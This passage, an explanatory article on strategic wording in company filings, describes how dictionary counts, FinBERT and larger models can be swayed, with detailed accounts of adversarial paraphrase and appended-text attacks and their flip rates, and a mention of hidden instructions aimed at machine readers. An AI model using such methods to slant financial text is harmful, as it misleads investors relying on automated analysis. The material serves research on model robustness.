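# Whether strategic wording can still sway language-model financial analysts

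## What is strategic wording, and how did it fool programs that count words?

Strategic wording means choosing language to improve how a reader judges a company without changing the underlying facts. A company whose sales fell can write that sales "declined", that they "came in at $46 million" or that they "reflect a year of transition", and all three statements may be true. Since the early 2000s, software has done a growing share of the reading, so companies have a reason to find out which words it counts.

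US law requires most of the documents that such software reads. A listed company files an annual report (Form 10-K) and quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, which posts them on a public database called EDGAR. Accounting rules closely govern the figures in these reports, but managers have more freedom in the prose, especially in Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), where they explain the results. Most large companies also hold earnings calls, in which managers present the quarter's results by phone or web and take analysts' questions.

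Investors try to measure the tone of financial text, meaning how positive or negative it sounds, as distinct from the facts it reports. The oldest automatic method is a dictionary count, in which a program counts the words in a text that appear on fixed lists of positive and negative words. FinBERT is a small language model that researchers tuned to label financial sentences positive, negative or neutral. It is based on BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. Unlike a dictionary count, it takes into account the order and interaction of words, so it can label "impairment" and "no impairment" differently. Such models work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. Large general models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also summarise a filing, forecast earnings from it or give advice on the share. A language-model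 reader is any language model, small or large, that does one of these jobs on financial text. Small and large models differ a good deal, so a trick that works on FinBERT may not work on a large model.

### The count and the way around it

In its usual form the dictionary measure is

negative tone (%) = 100 × listed negative words ÷ total words

A company might write, "Revenue declined from $50 million to $46 million after a customer terminated a supply contract, and the company reported a loss of $3 million." Not counting the figures, this sentence has 21 words. Three of them ("declined", "terminated" and "loss") are on the list of negative words that finance researchers use most, so its negative tone is 3/21, or 14.3%. The company could report the same facts by writing, "Revenue went from $50 million to $46 million after a customer ended a supply contract, and the company's expenses were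 $3 million more than its revenue." None of these words are on the list, so the negative tone is zero.

Loughran and McDonald (2011) drew up that list in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* because the commonly used one, from a Harvard dictionary for psychology and sociology, misclassified many words in company reports. In 50,115 annual reports, 73.8% of the words it counted as negative were ordinary accounting terms like tax, cost, capital and liability. ("Expenses", in the rewritten sentence, is another.) Their replacement has 2,337 words, including "restated", "litigation" and "misstatement". Companies whose reports contained a higher proportion of these words tended to have lower stock returns over the four days from filing.

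Loughran and McDonald could have used share-price reactions to pick out the most telling words, but they expected managers who knew of such a list to avoid those words systematically. They chose a long list to make avoidance harder. The length helps less than it might seem to, because a few words account for much of the count. "Loss" and "losses" alone make up about 15% of the negative words counted in their annual reports, and the thirty most common words make up half. *The colour of finance words* (García, Hu and Rohrer, 2022) later built dictionaries from price reactions, with two-word phrases to help separate a word's senses. These dictionaries predicted price movements better on fresh data, but they would also give a manager who obtained them an even better guide to what to leave out. Anyone can download the 2011 list in the University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary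 w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024), which flags each negative word with the year it joined the list.

### Finding the companies with machine readers

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, tested whether companies started to avoid the listed words. They compared companies that could expect many machine readers with companies that could expect few. Nobody keeps a register of machine readers, so they needed indirect measures.

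The main measure comes from the SEC's server logs, which recorded the internet address behind each download from EDGAR until June 2017. Cao and colleagues counted an address as a machine on any day it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies, and they also counted the web crawlers identified in the logs. For each new filing, they averaged the machine downloads that the company's filings received over the previous four quarters, counting only the first seven days after each posting, and took the logarithm of that average. Because the measure uses earlier downloads, it reflects the machine readership a company could expect while writing the new filing.

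*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (2020), a working paper by Cao and colleagues, covers 324,607 annual and quarterly reports from 2004 to 2016 in its June 2022 draft. Machine downloads of such reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads. Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, two hedge funds that trade by algorithm, were the top institutional downloaders. Cao and colleagues call the measure an upper bound, since a downloaded report may go unread. Two checks support the measure. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, the first trade in the profitable direction came 13 to 22 seconds sooner after a filing appeared. Companies with more machine downloads also formatted their filings in ways that software parses more easily, while other downloads were not linked to easier formatting.

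Two further measures are based on a company's shareholders. "AI ownership" is the percentage of the company's shares owned by investment firms that had advertised AI-related jobs in the past five years. "AI talent supply" is the share of working-age people with information-technology degrees in the states where the company's investors are headquartered, weighted by how much each investor owns. The second measure is cruder, but it is useful because most investors chose their headquarters before AI mattered to them and for reasons unrelated to how any one company writes.

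### Before and after the 2011 list

The central comparison is a difference-in-differences: how much more did wording change, after the list came out, at companies with many machine readers than at companies with few? In simplified form the regression is

negative tone = β₁ (machine downloads × after 2011) + β₂ (machine downloads) + controls

The controls include size, profitability, debt, growth, past share returns and volatility, along with year effects and either company or industry effects. The analysis excludes filings from 2011. If companies were writing for programs that used the new list, β₁ should be negative for words on that list and near zero for the Harvard words, which had been available since the 1990s and gained no new users in 2011.

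Cao and colleagues found something close to this. After 2011, a one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads, meaning nearly six times as many, went with a further fall of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in negative tone on the Loughran-McDonald list. The average filing scores 1.63%, so the fall is about 5% of the average, or 0.15 standard deviations. In a report of 20,000 words, the median length of an annual report in Loughran and McDonald's sample, this is a light edit, around 20 fewer negative words out of some 325. The figure is an average, so some companies may have edited heavily while others did nothing.

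The Harvard score did not fall, and in the version with company effects it rose slightly. The rise is striking because nearly half of the 2011 words are also on the Harvard list. Cao and colleagues read it as a hint that unlisted synonyms were replacing listed words.

The timing also fits. The gap between the two scores followed a similar path in the third of filings with the most machine downloads and the third with the fewest until 2011, then diverged. Loughran and McDonald had published other lists alongside the negative one, covering litigation, uncertainty, and strong and weak modal words such as "must" and "could". Companies with more machine readers used fewer words of all four kinds after 2011, and their use of litigation words fell by 0.19 standard deviations.

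Two things complicate the comparison of filings before and after 2011. Loughran and McDonald's paper had circulated publicly since 2009, so 2011 is not a clean starting date, although the paper had few citations before publication. Companies were also recovering from a financial crisis after 2011 and had less bad news to report. Cao and colleagues added controls for accounting misstatements, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives, and the result held. Their tally of the words that companies dropped most is more exposed to this problem, because it compares all filings before and after 2011, regardless of readership. The ten words with the largest percentage drops, led by "restatement", "declined", "misstatement", "closure" and "late", fell by between 10% and 35%. Some of the drop in "declined" must reflect sales that had stopped declining.

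Managers' voices show a related pattern. In 43,462 recordings of earnings calls from 2010 to 2016, software rated managers' voices 0.28 standard deviations more positive for each additional standard deviation of machine downloads. Because good results make people cheerful, Cao and colleagues also controlled for the earnings surprise, which is reported earnings per share minus the consensus (analysts' median forecast), divided by the share price. The estimate barely changed. However, this test has no before-and-after comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the test on words.

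### Which companies adjusted most, and what that says about intent

If striking out negative words were free, every company would strike them all and the score would soon mean nothing. Cao and colleagues set out the trade-off in a small model. Managers gain from a higher share price, but slanting the tone exposes them to lawsuits and loss of reputation, at a cost that grows with the square of the slant. The amount of slant that suits them best is

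a* = kΣ₀ ÷ [4c(Σ₀ + Σₙ)]

where k is the managers' gain from a higher price, c sets the cost of slanting, Σ₀ is the uncertainty about the company's value, and Σₙ is the noise that enters when a machine parses the filing. The slant grows with the reward and shrinks with the legal risk. It also grows as parsing gets cleaner, because machine traders then act more forcefully on what they extract. All of this rests on an assumption that traders do not fully discount the slant they ought to expect. With readers who did, there would be much less to gain.

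The data tend to fit the model's predictions. Among the quarter of companies whose industries faced the highest risk of litigation, the shift away from listed words after 2011 was about 40% smaller than elsewhere. It was about a third larger among companies with the greatest need for outside finance, which have the most to gain from a good impression. The finance result is statistically weaker than the litigation result, reaching only the 10% level on a one-sided test.

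This is the closest the study comes to showing motive. It shows that wording changed more at companies with more machine readers, and that the change involved words from one particular list soon after that list appeared. It cannot show that any manager read the list. Lawyers or investor-relations consultants may have passed on the advice without saying where it came from, and a manager who follows it need not intend to mislead anyone. Machine readers were also not distributed at random, since larger companies with heavily traded shares attract more of them. Company effects remove differences that stay fixed over time, but not a difference that emerged after 2011 for some other reason. The evidence about individuals is anecdotal. Luke Ellis, as chief executive of the hedge-fund firm Man Group, was coached to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up, and press accounts describe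 investor-relations departments running draft disclosures through software before release.

A lower count of negative words could have fooled the programs' owners only if the facts behind it stayed the same, and the study controls for company performance but cannot control for every fact. Cao and colleagues report that negative tone, as measured by the 2011 list, became a weaker predictor of share returns after the list was published, as one would expect if companies had learned to manage it. They add that published trading signals commonly fade anyway as more investors trade on them. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* used embeddings to track the listed words over time and found that the negative ones became less negative in annual reports. Companies may have adapted to the list, or the change may be ordinary drift in how people write.

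### The second test, around BERT

Because 2011 was a single event, Cao and colleagues repeated the exercise around 2018, when Google published BERT. The download logs had ended by then, so they relied on AI ownership and AI talent supply, and they compared 2016 and 2017 with 2019. They ran FinBERT over each MD&A and used the share of sentences it labelled negative in place of a word count.

That share fell more after 2018 at companies whose investors had more AI capacity. The result holds for both measures of readership, in samples of roughly 6,400 and 6,600 annual reports, and when the business description is tested along with the MD&A. It is stronger for AI talent supply (a t-statistic of −3.6) than for AI ownership (−2.1). Cao and colleagues report regression coefficients for this test but no standardised effect, so there is no figure to compare with the 0.15 standard deviations from the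 word-list test.

The finding tentatively suggests that companies respond to programs that use context, as well as to word lists. The "after" period is only one year long, however, and the version of FinBERT that did the scoring dates from 2020. No company could have polished its 2019 report against that version, although BERT itself was free to download. Companies may also have just kept avoiding words like "loss" and "terminated", which would probably have lowered FinBERT's count of negative sentences even if they gave no thought to context. The test covers what companies wrote, not whether a language model would still detect bad news in a sentence after the writer had softened it, and the data end three years before ChatGPT appeared.

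### Four ways to sway a reader

Strategic wording includes more than avoiding listed words. The invented company that lost its customer can swap words, as it did when "declined" became "went", or reword whole sentences, changing their grammar and structure as well as their vocabulary. An adversarial paraphrase is a rewording that keeps the same meaning for people but that the writer chose because it changes a model's output.

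The company can also leave the bad sentence intact and change the text around it. Framing means presenting the same facts in different words, order or emphasis, for instance by opening with the $46 million of revenue and leaving the loss to a footnote. It also includes upbeat commentary such as "strong foundations for the year ahead", which adds a positive tone but no fact that an analyst could check. This can also fool dictionary counts, because each extra neutral or cheerful word increases the total word count and so lowers the share of negative words.

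Finally, the company can insert hidden text: characters or instructions that a machine reads but a person looking at the page can't see. The simplest example is white letters on a white background. With the other methods, an investor who reads closely has at least a chance of noticing the slant, because the words are visible.

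## Does swapping words still work on a model that reads context?

Replacing "declined" with "went" changes a dictionary count. FinBERT and the large general models represent each word partly through the words around it, so a synonym in an otherwise unchanged sentence should make much less difference. The tests so far mostly support this for plain synonyms, although FinBERT's resistance to them may not be due to accurate interpretation of the text.

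### How context changes a score

Estrada (2025), in the Fortune article *How AI is changing earnings call analysis—and stock picks*, gives "growth slowed less than expected" as a phrase that is positive despite its negative words. The news is good only compared with a forecast, but that comparison matters most to investors because share prices already reflect forecasts.

A dictionary that lists "slowed" as negative scores "Growth slowed less than expected" as 20% negative, because one of the sentence's five words is on the list. "Growth slowed more than expected" gets the same score, although it is the opposite news, because neither "less" nor "more" is listed. If the company replaces "slowed" with "moderated", which is not on the list, both sentences score zero.

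FinBERT first splits the sentence into tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000. Each token is a whole word or a piece of a rarer word. It starts with an embedding that depends only on the token and its position, so "slowed" starts with the same embedding whether the next word is "less" or "more".

The next step, called self-attention, mixes in the context. The model recalculates the numbers for each word as a weighted sum of information from every word in the sentence:

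new vector for word i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from word j, and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to one. The model calculates new weights for each sentence, using what it learned in training about how words relate to each other. It can therefore combine "slowed" with information from "growth", the thing that slowed, and "less than expected", which compares the slowdown with the forecast. FinBERT repeats this step in 12 layers, with 12 sets of weights in each, so later layers can build on combinations from earlier ones.

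A small classifier then turns the result into a score z for each of the three labels, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(positive) = exp(z₊) ÷ [exp(z₊) + exp(z₋) + exp(z₀)]

If the scores were, for example, 2.0 for positive, 0.5 for negative and 1.0 for neutral, the probabilities would be 63%, 14% and 23%, and the label would be positive. Replacing "less" with "more" changes the vector for "slowed" and can change the label to negative. Large general models also use attention, on a much larger scale, but they write an answer instead of choosing among three fixed labels.

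Replacing "slowed" with "moderated" should have little effect on a model that reads context. The two words appear in similar sentences, so training gives them similar embeddings, and the rest of the sentence is unchanged. The score may still shift slightly, which is reasonable because "moderated" is a gentler word. A swap that removes the word showing the direction of change is harder for the model to handle. For example, "Revenue went from $50 million to $46 million" has no word for falling, so the model has to compare the two figures.

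The asset manager AllianceBernstein gives examples from earnings calls in Advisor Perspectives (2024). On a scale from −1 to 1, its word count scored an analyst's routine remark −0.20 because the remark contained the word "questions", while a context-aware model scored it as almost neutral. The word count gave "Nice quarter" a zero because neither word was on its list, but the model scored the phrase as positive. AllianceBernstein chose these examples to illustrate the difference, so they don't show how large it is in general.

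### GPT-3 against the dictionaries

Leippold (2023), in *Sentiment spin*, tested both kinds of reader directly. The test sentences came from the Financial PhraseBank, a collection from financial news that Malo and colleagues published in 2014. Human annotators had labelled each sentence positive, negative or neutral, so a program's answers could be checked against theirs. Leippold used GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, to reword the sentences in ways that would mislead a program counting keywords.

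In the working-paper version, *Sentiment Spin* (2023), these attacks succeeded close to 99% of the time on the negative sentences. Loughran and McDonald had made their word list long so that avoiding it would be tedious, but GPT-3 made avoiding it easy.

Context-aware methods such as BERT, by contrast, remained robust. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) reports that in the same work, FinBERT also labelled financial sentiment better than GPT-3 did with only a few examples. GPT-3 could reword text to get around a word list, but it was worse at judging tone than this much smaller specialist model. The ranking comes from the GPT-3 generation and is weak evidence about the large models of 2026.

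The test may also have overstated FinBERT's robustness, because developers had fine-tuned the standard version on the PhraseBank. A model that has learned the right label for a sentence is more likely to label it correctly after a few words change, an advantage it would not have on a company's new filing.

The rewordings in Leippold's 2023 study also exploited reliance on a word list, which FinBERT doesn't use. There is no particular reason to expect a synonym chosen to avoid listed words to mislead FinBERT, and an attacker can do better by choosing words for their effect on the model. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) misled models that predict share prices from tweets by replacing a single word, and Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, later attacked FinBERT with paraphrases of whole sentences. Leippold's 2023 result is best taken as evidence about the older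 tactic of avoiding listed words.

### When FinBERT ought to change its mind

A model can keep the same label after a synonym swap because it detects that the meaning is unchanged, or because the swapped word had little effect on its output. Replacing the word with its opposite helps distinguish these cases, since a model that responds to meaning should then change the label.

Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, ran such a test on FinBERT. They began with 657 sentences from the PhraseBank and two other collections, one of news and one of tweets. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to select 317 that named a company and gave a figure for its performance. They then used it to replace the key financial term in each, changing "profit" to "loss", "revenue" to "cost" or "earnings" to "losses", while keeping the numbers and names the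 same.

FinBERT kept its original label in 288 of the 317 cases, or 91%. It did so for 94% of the sentences it had first labelled negative and 90% of those it had labelled positive. The label stayed positive when a sentence about Neste Oil's operating profit rising to €145 million was changed to be about its operating cost. Another sentence kept its negative label when a 16% drop in earnings at the Austrian postal company became a 16% drop in losses. FinBERT did change its label when a growing operating profit at Marimekko, a Finnish design company, became a growing operating loss.

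Cioboata and Bildea conclude that FinBERT relies on verbs such as "rose" and "dropped" and on the figures beside them, and doesn't properly combine the verb with the noun. The examples fit that explanation, but they leave measuring how much attention the swapped words receive to later work. The 91% probably overstates the failure, because the test counts every unchanged label as an error. "Cost" is not a true opposite of "revenue", since a growing company usually has rising costs, and some sentences may contain other news that justifies the old label.

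A company that calls a loss a profit has changed the facts, so this test doesn't involve strategic wording. But it makes Leippold's result look less reassuring. If FinBERT gives little weight to the noun, it will pass any test that replaces the noun with a synonym, whether or not it understood the sentence.

It also suggests that synonyms for the verb might still work. In *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, tommijohnsen describes a case from Leippold and Turetken's later work. FinBERT labels a sentence positive when it says that a company "narrowed" its net loss, but replacing the verb with "fell" turns the label negative, although the loss got smaller either way. This swap makes good news look bad, so a company that knew about the quirk would write "narrowed", which is honest and gets the positive label.

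### The case that language models end the game

Investors who trade using computer models have good reason to hope that large language models are harder to fool than earlier programs. *Execs can game sentiment engines, but can they fool LLMs?*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, says that executives who adapted their language to investors' programs seemed for a while to have the advantage. The investment strategist Joachim Klement, quoted in Fortune (2024), thinks ChatGPT makes it "much harder to get away with deception and distraction".

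Chen, who works at the Dutch asset manager Robeco, is more guarded in Advisor Perspectives (2023): "Executives have been coached on saying the right words." Robeco's software therefore looks for things that are harder to fake, such as whether managers are concrete, sound unscripted and answer analysts' questions directly. Robeco would have little reason to measure things other than tone if a better reader of tone were enough.

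The figures most often quoted for the optimistic view come from S&P Global Market Intelligence, a financial data company. Ao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Familiar Signal, New Context*, scored US earnings calls since 2010 with a fine-tuned language model and with a word list. They simulated a long-short strategy for each, buying the shares with the best scores and betting against those with the worst. The language-model strategy would have returned 8.4% a year and the word-list strategy 4.2%. The word list's returns have weakened in recent years, while the language model's have held up. Ao and colleagues attribute the weakening partly to the many investors who now use word lists and partly to companies "refining their language to game the algorithms".

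S&P sells a data service built on language-model scores of this kind, and the returns are simulated. Even at face value, they don't show that the model resists managed language. Ao told Estrada that "the real edge is precision", meaning that language models separate material information from noise. The results support this. Sentiment about events that the model rated highly important earned 6.4% a year, against 1.7% for events it rated unimportant. But a model can beat a word count by a wide margin by ignoring unimportant text, and still accept the company's own description of the important events.

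The steady recent returns may have another explanation, based on what Ao and colleagues say about word lists. If a signal fades when many investors trade on it, a newer and more expensive signal will fade later, however easy it is to game. Also, ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so for most of the period managers had little reason to write with large language models in mind. The simulation therefore mainly shows how a language model reads text written for people and word-counting programs.

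### Do the two kinds of reader share a weakness?

Ao and colleagues also report that the language-model signals are significantly correlated with the word-list signals, which they take as confirmation that both measure the same "ground truth". Estrada says the two "closely match". If they do, and companies have been managing the word-list score for years, the language-model signals may contain some of the same distortion.

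A simple model shows why the correlation can't settle this. Let F be the part of a score that reflects how the company is really doing, and S the slant that its writers add:

word-list score = F + dS + noise
language-model score = F + mS + noise

The numbers d and m say how strongly each reader responds to slant. If F, S and the noise are unrelated to one another, the covariance of the two scores is

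Var(F) + d × m × Var(S)

The first term is positive even when m is zero, so a language model unaffected by slant would still agree with the word list, because both respond to real news. If m is above zero, the second term adds to the agreement, so a high correlation is consistent with either case. Distinguishing them requires changing the wording while keeping the facts the same, as Leippold did for FinBERT.

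"Significantly correlated" is also a weaker claim than "closely match". It means that a relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, and in a large sample even a loose relationship can be significant. CAIA, a professional body for alternative investments, has published correlations for sections of earnings calls. ChatGPT's scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the Loughran-McDonald word count and 0.54 with FinBERT's scores, while FinBERT's scores and the word count had a correlation of 0.39. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so ChatGPT and the word count shared only about 16%. The S&P signals may agree more closely than that. But with correlations like CAIA's, ChatGPT could often disagree with the word count, either because it corrects for some of the slant or because it makes different mistakes.

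In AllianceBernstein's simulation on large US companies, a dollar invested at the start of 2010 grew to $1.16 with a word count and to $1.43 with context-aware models. AllianceBernstein attributes the gap to managers who "inoculate" their calls with positive words. But the context-aware signal has also weakened in the last few years, and AllianceBernstein suspects that managers are using more positive phrasing. It didn't test this, and the decline could equally well be explained by more investors trading on the same signal. If the suspicion is right, managers can sway a model with cheerful passages, rather than swapped words, even when it reads the tone correctly.

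### What is known about current models

Most direct tests of synonym swaps in financial text have been run on dictionaries and FinBERT. For large general models, the nearest evidence comes from outside finance. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to rewrite standard test material, including the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, with synonyms. The scores of several models, including Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large (both from late 2024), changed by statistically significant amounts. This shows that word choice can affect large models, but the effect may not carry over to financial text. A synonym can blur a technical term in an exam question, and judging whether "moderated" is still bad news is an easier task.

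A company that replaces "loss" with a gentler word and changes nothing else probably gains very little when a 2026 model reads its filing. These models use the same basic mechanism that protected FinBERT from synonyms chosen to avoid word lists, and they are far better at working out what a sentence means. This is still an inference, because the size of the effect on real filings has not yet been measured.

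Swapping words also keeps some of its value because tools that count positive and negative words are still in use. S&P Global continues to publish a "net positivity" score for earnings calls, which is the ratio of positive to negative words. In the second quarter of 2025, as new US tariffs took shape, the average score for S&P 500 companies fell from 1.34 to 1.09. If the companies had replaced a tenth of their negative words with neutral synonyms, the average would have fallen only to 1.21 (1.09/0.9), nearly halving the drop.

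## Can a rewording that keeps the meaning change a model's verdict?

In 2023, FinBERT withstood rewordings that Leippold had designed to defeat word-list methods. An attacker can instead write many versions of a sentence and keep the ones that FinBERT is most likely to misclassify. In later tests, such rewordings changed FinBERT's label on 30% to 54% of sentences.

These adversarial paraphrases have to keep the meaning for people and change the model's label. Either condition is easy to meet alone. Most ordinary rewordings keep both the meaning and the label, while a false statement about profits may well change both. The usual measure of success is the flip rate:

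flip rate (%) = 100 × texts whose label changes ÷ texts tested

The attacker's success rate will be much higher if one success in 25 attempts is enough than if only one rewording is allowed. The rate also counts every change of label, although a company with bad news only wants changes from negative to neutral or positive.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model's internals, including its embeddings and its gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the results. Anyone can download FinBERT, so a company has white-box access to the standard version, but not to a version that a hedge fund has retrained privately or to the closed models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The company could still develop a paraphrase on a public model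 and hope it also works on the private one.

*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* tested the earliest of the attacks on financial models, a white-box attack on three academic models that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall. Twitter users can't edit each other's tweets, so the attack added a quote tweet that repeated a real one with a single word replaced. It reversed 12% to 20% of the models' correct predictions. Random replacements reversed 5% to 12%, so part of the effect was general instability in the models. The attack worked better when the altered tweet replaced the original, which is closer to what a company can do when it edits its own report.

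In a two-year trading simulation on one of the models, the added tweets cost an investor who started with $10,000 a further $3,200. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* quotes one of the researchers, Dakuo Wang, as saying an attacker doesn't need access to the investor's model. But the experiments used the target models' gradients, and the researchers thought traders probably weren't using these models directly.

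### How GPT-4o attacked FinBERT

*An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*, Can Türetken's 2024 master's thesis at the University of Zurich, first described a simpler method that needs neither gradients nor the correct labels. Leippold and Turetken then developed it in their 2026 *Journal of Banking & Finance* paper. They attacked FinBERT and FinGPT, the latter an open model fine-tuned from a general language model for financial tasks.

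The most detailed public description of the results is a review by tommijohnsen. For each sentence, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases that keep the facts and the meaning. The attacker then ranks them by a ratio:

similarity to the original according to GPT-4o ÷ similarity to the original according to the target model

Suppose GPT-4o scores one paraphrase's similarity to the original at 0.95 and FinBERT scores it at 0.90, a ratio of about 1.06. A second paraphrase gets 0.93 from GPT-4o but only 0.60 from FinBERT, a ratio of 1.55. The second is the better candidate because FinBERT rates it as much less similar to the original, even though it means almost the same thing. GPT-4o then checks that the sentiment is unchanged, and the attacker tries the three best candidates on the target model.

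Leippold and Turetken call the method white-box, presumably because it uses the target's embeddings. tommijohnsen calls it black-box because it uses no gradients. Either way, a company could run it directly only against a model whose embeddings it can obtain, such as one it can download.

The tests used the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of tweets about financial news, and SEntFiN, a collection of news headlines. Leippold and Turetken's abstract says only that the labels changed for "a substantial proportion" of the samples. tommijohnsen gives these flip rates:

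| Test sentences | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | low forties |
| SEntFiN | 50% | low forties |

On the PhraseBank, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. These drops are consistent with the flip rates. Each is slightly smaller than the share of labels that changed, as expected if a few of the changes affected sentences the model had already got wrong. A second summary, Klement's *tripping up sentiment indicators*, gives a typical flip rate of about 40% for the GPT-type model, close to tommijohnsen's figures for tweets and headlines.

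Both models had trained on the PhraseBank, an advantage they wouldn't have on a new filing, so in that respect the higher rates are more relevant. But tweets and headlines are short and often clipped, so they may be harder to label than a full sentence from an annual report.

### Which rewordings worked

Leippold and Turetken found three recurring weaknesses. The first is that both models depend on words like "rose" and "fell" to tell which way a figure moved. If a paraphrase puts last year's figure first, or replaces "rose to" with "reached", a reader can still compare the two numbers, but the models often fail to. A company with falling sales could benefit from this, because FinBERT might well label "Revenue went from $50 million to $46 million" neutral.

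Double negatives cause similar trouble, as when "fell" replaces "narrowed" in a sentence about a shrinking loss. A single word with a bad association can also outweigh the rest of the sentence. FinBERT labeled a forecast of sales between €950 million and €1 billion neutral, but labeled it negative when a paraphrase said sales would "fall between" the same two figures. Cioboata and Bildea found signs of the same reliance on verbs when they gave FinBERT reversed sentences.

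Other flips are harder to explain. In one of tommijohnsen's examples, the model's label is positive when operating profit "rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" but neutral when profit "increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million". The second version has two words for rising, so a missing direction can't be the cause. It leaves out the percentage, but a reader can work that out from the figures. A company that wanted to exploit quirks like this would have to test its drafts on the model, because no simple writing rule would predict them.

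The flip rates are also weak evidence of how often a company could improve its own label. FinGPT's most common error was changing positive sentences to neutral, which it did to 35% of them in the tweets and 36% in the headlines. It changed fewer than 11% of positive sentences to negative. FinBERT changed positive to negative more often. tommijohnsen points out that for an investor, a change to neutral only cancels a trade, while a change to the opposite label reverses it. Both are bad for the company. FinBERT's changes between positive and neutral were roughly balanced, so some labels improved, but neither summary includes how often a negative sentence received a better label.

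Klement doubts that outsiders could use the method in practice, since hedge funds take their text from official feeds and an attacker would have to break into one. That is a good objection to fake news but not to strategic wording, because the company writes the official text and can choose among paraphrases before publishing it.

### Adding text to the sentence

The highest success rates come from an attack that adds text. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, AAAI artificial-intelligence conference, 2026) presents ChameleonAttack, which searches for a string of tokens that pushes the model towards the wrong answer when appended to the original text.

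Because trying every possible string would take far too long, the attack starts with a weighted blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary at each position and uses the model's gradients to adjust the weights. It gradually narrows each blend to a single token. The resulting string is effective but usually gibberish, so a second language model turns it into fluent text.

Liu and colleagues tested four models on the PhraseBank and two collections of social-media posts. Depending on the kind of sentence, the attack succeeded 91% to 93% of the time on FinBERT, 89% to 92% on FinGPT, 88% to 91% on BERT and 85% to 87% on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. TextFooler, an older method that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded only 6% to 9% of the time on FinBERT. This is further evidence that plain synonyms have little effect on FinBERT, even when the attacker picks them to mislead it.

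The attack also worked on AI agents built on small general models with seven or eight billion parameters. The accuracy of FinRobot, an agent for researching shares, fell from 89% to 36% when it ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and from 77% to 30% on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. These models write answers and follow instructions, so the weakness isn't confined to classifiers like FinBERT. However, they are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and Liu and colleagues say the need for white-box access limits what can be concluded from their results about closed models.

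ChameleonAttack isn't strictly a paraphrase, because it adds text. If the added text is positive about the company, a more positive label may be reasonable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gibberish version scored only 0.25 for similarity to the original, and the fluent version scored 0.85. These scores come from comparing embeddings, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the added text didn't change the investment message.

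### Why a small change for one model can be a large one for another

Leippold and Turetken's ratio identifies rewordings on which two models disagree. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) work out how large that disagreement can get. They let the attacker move a sentence by at most a distance η in the embeddings of a reference model, which stands in for human judgement of meaning, and ask how far the sentence can then move in the target model's embeddings.

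Real text changes a word at a time, but the theory treats small rewordings as if they could vary smoothly. A list of numbers u records how much of each kind of rewording the attacker uses. For small changes, the squared distances are approximately

reference model: uᵀBu
target model: uᵀAu

The matrices B and A record how strongly each model's embedding responds to each kind of rewording. The attacker wants to make uᵀAu as large as possible while keeping uᵀBu no larger than η². At the best choice of u, there is no way to gain more movement in the target without also using more of the budget in the reference. This means that

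Au = λBu

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives uᵀAu = λη², so the target moves by η√λ. The attacker therefore moves the target furthest with the largest λ that solves the equation, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call λ*.

Take an invented example with two kinds of rewording, changing the verb (u₁) and reordering the sentence (u₂). Suppose the squared distances are

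reference model: u₁² + 4u₂²
target model: 25u₁² + 16u₂²

The two solutions for λ are 25/1 = 25 and 16/4 = 4. Let the budget η be 0.1. If the attacker uses all of it on the verb, u₁ is 0.1 and the target moves by √(25 × 0.01) = 0.5, five times the shift of 0.1 in the reference model. If the attacker uses it all on reordering, u₂ can be only 0.05, because the reference model is twice as sensitive to reordering as to a change of verb. The target then moves by √(16 × 0.0025) = 0.2. The target is almost as sensitive to reordering as to the verb, but reordering is a poor way to attack because the reference model is sensitive to it too.

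A large movement changes the label only if it carries the sentence across the boundary between two labels. Let γ be the distance to that boundary in the target's embeddings. In the simplified model, the attacker can flip the label if and only if

η√Σ > γ, where Σ = wᵀJB⁻¹Jᵀw

Here w is a unit vector pointing straight at the boundary, J is the matrix that converts a rewording u into movement in the target, and A = JᵀJ. Σ measures how far the attacker can push the sentence towards the boundary, while λ* measures how far the attacker can push it in any direction.

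Suppose the boundary in the example is 0.4 away. If changes to the verb push the sentence straight towards it, √Σ is 5, so the sentence can move 0.5 and the label flips. If only reordering pushes it that way, √Σ is 2, so the sentence can move just 0.2 and the label stays the same. Because λ* is 25 in both cases, it gives only a cautious test. If η√λ* is no larger than γ, no rewording within the budget can flip the label. If it is larger, a flip may or may not be possible.

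### How the theory did on FinBERT

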